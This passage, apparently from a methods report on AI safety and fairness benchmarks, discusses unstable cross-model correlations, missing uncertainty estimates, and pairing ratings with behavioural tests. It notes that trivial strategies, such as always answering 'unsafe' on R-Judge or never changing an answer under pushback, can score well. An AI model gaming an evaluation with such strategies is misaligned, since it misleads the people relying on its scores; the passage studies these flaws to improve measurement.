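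Estimating the correlation matrix across models reliably takes many models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents and at first found an apparent trade-off between two of them, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.92, so the two scores could be clearly distinct or nearly redundant. Benchmark makers often leave such intervals out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

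To reduce the influence of answering habits, the benchmark maker could add a second method, such as separate groups of raters or choices with real stakes, as described earlier. If fairness and trustworthiness were still strongly correlated after both changes, that would be much better evidence that the two go together.

Each rating should be paired with a behavioural test that measures the property the rating is named after, in the same kind of conversation. Naveed and Fain recommend measuring accuracy, agreement and style within one interaction, which would show whether people still prefer the more agreeable model when its errors affect them. The table lists a suggested second method and behavioural test for each of the three ratings.

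| Rating | Second method | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | New raters compare the model's replies to matched questions about two groups or parties | Share of stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions, reported separately from accuracy on informative ones |
| Fair | Participants choose which of the model's decisions to send to appeal | Change in the model's decisions when only the applicant's group changes |
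| Trustworthy | Participants stake money on the model's answers | Accuracy after a user pushes back, both when the user is right and when the user is wrong |

Each behavioural test needs a check against trivial strategies. A model that never changed its answer would look trustworthy if users in the test pushed back only when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues found this kind of problem in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.690 on the main metric, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

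When a rating and its behavioural test disagree, the benchmark maker should publish both figures rather than average them. If a model's fairness rating rises while its decisions still change with the applicant's group, the model has become more pleasing but not fairer, and averaging the two figures could make that look like progress.
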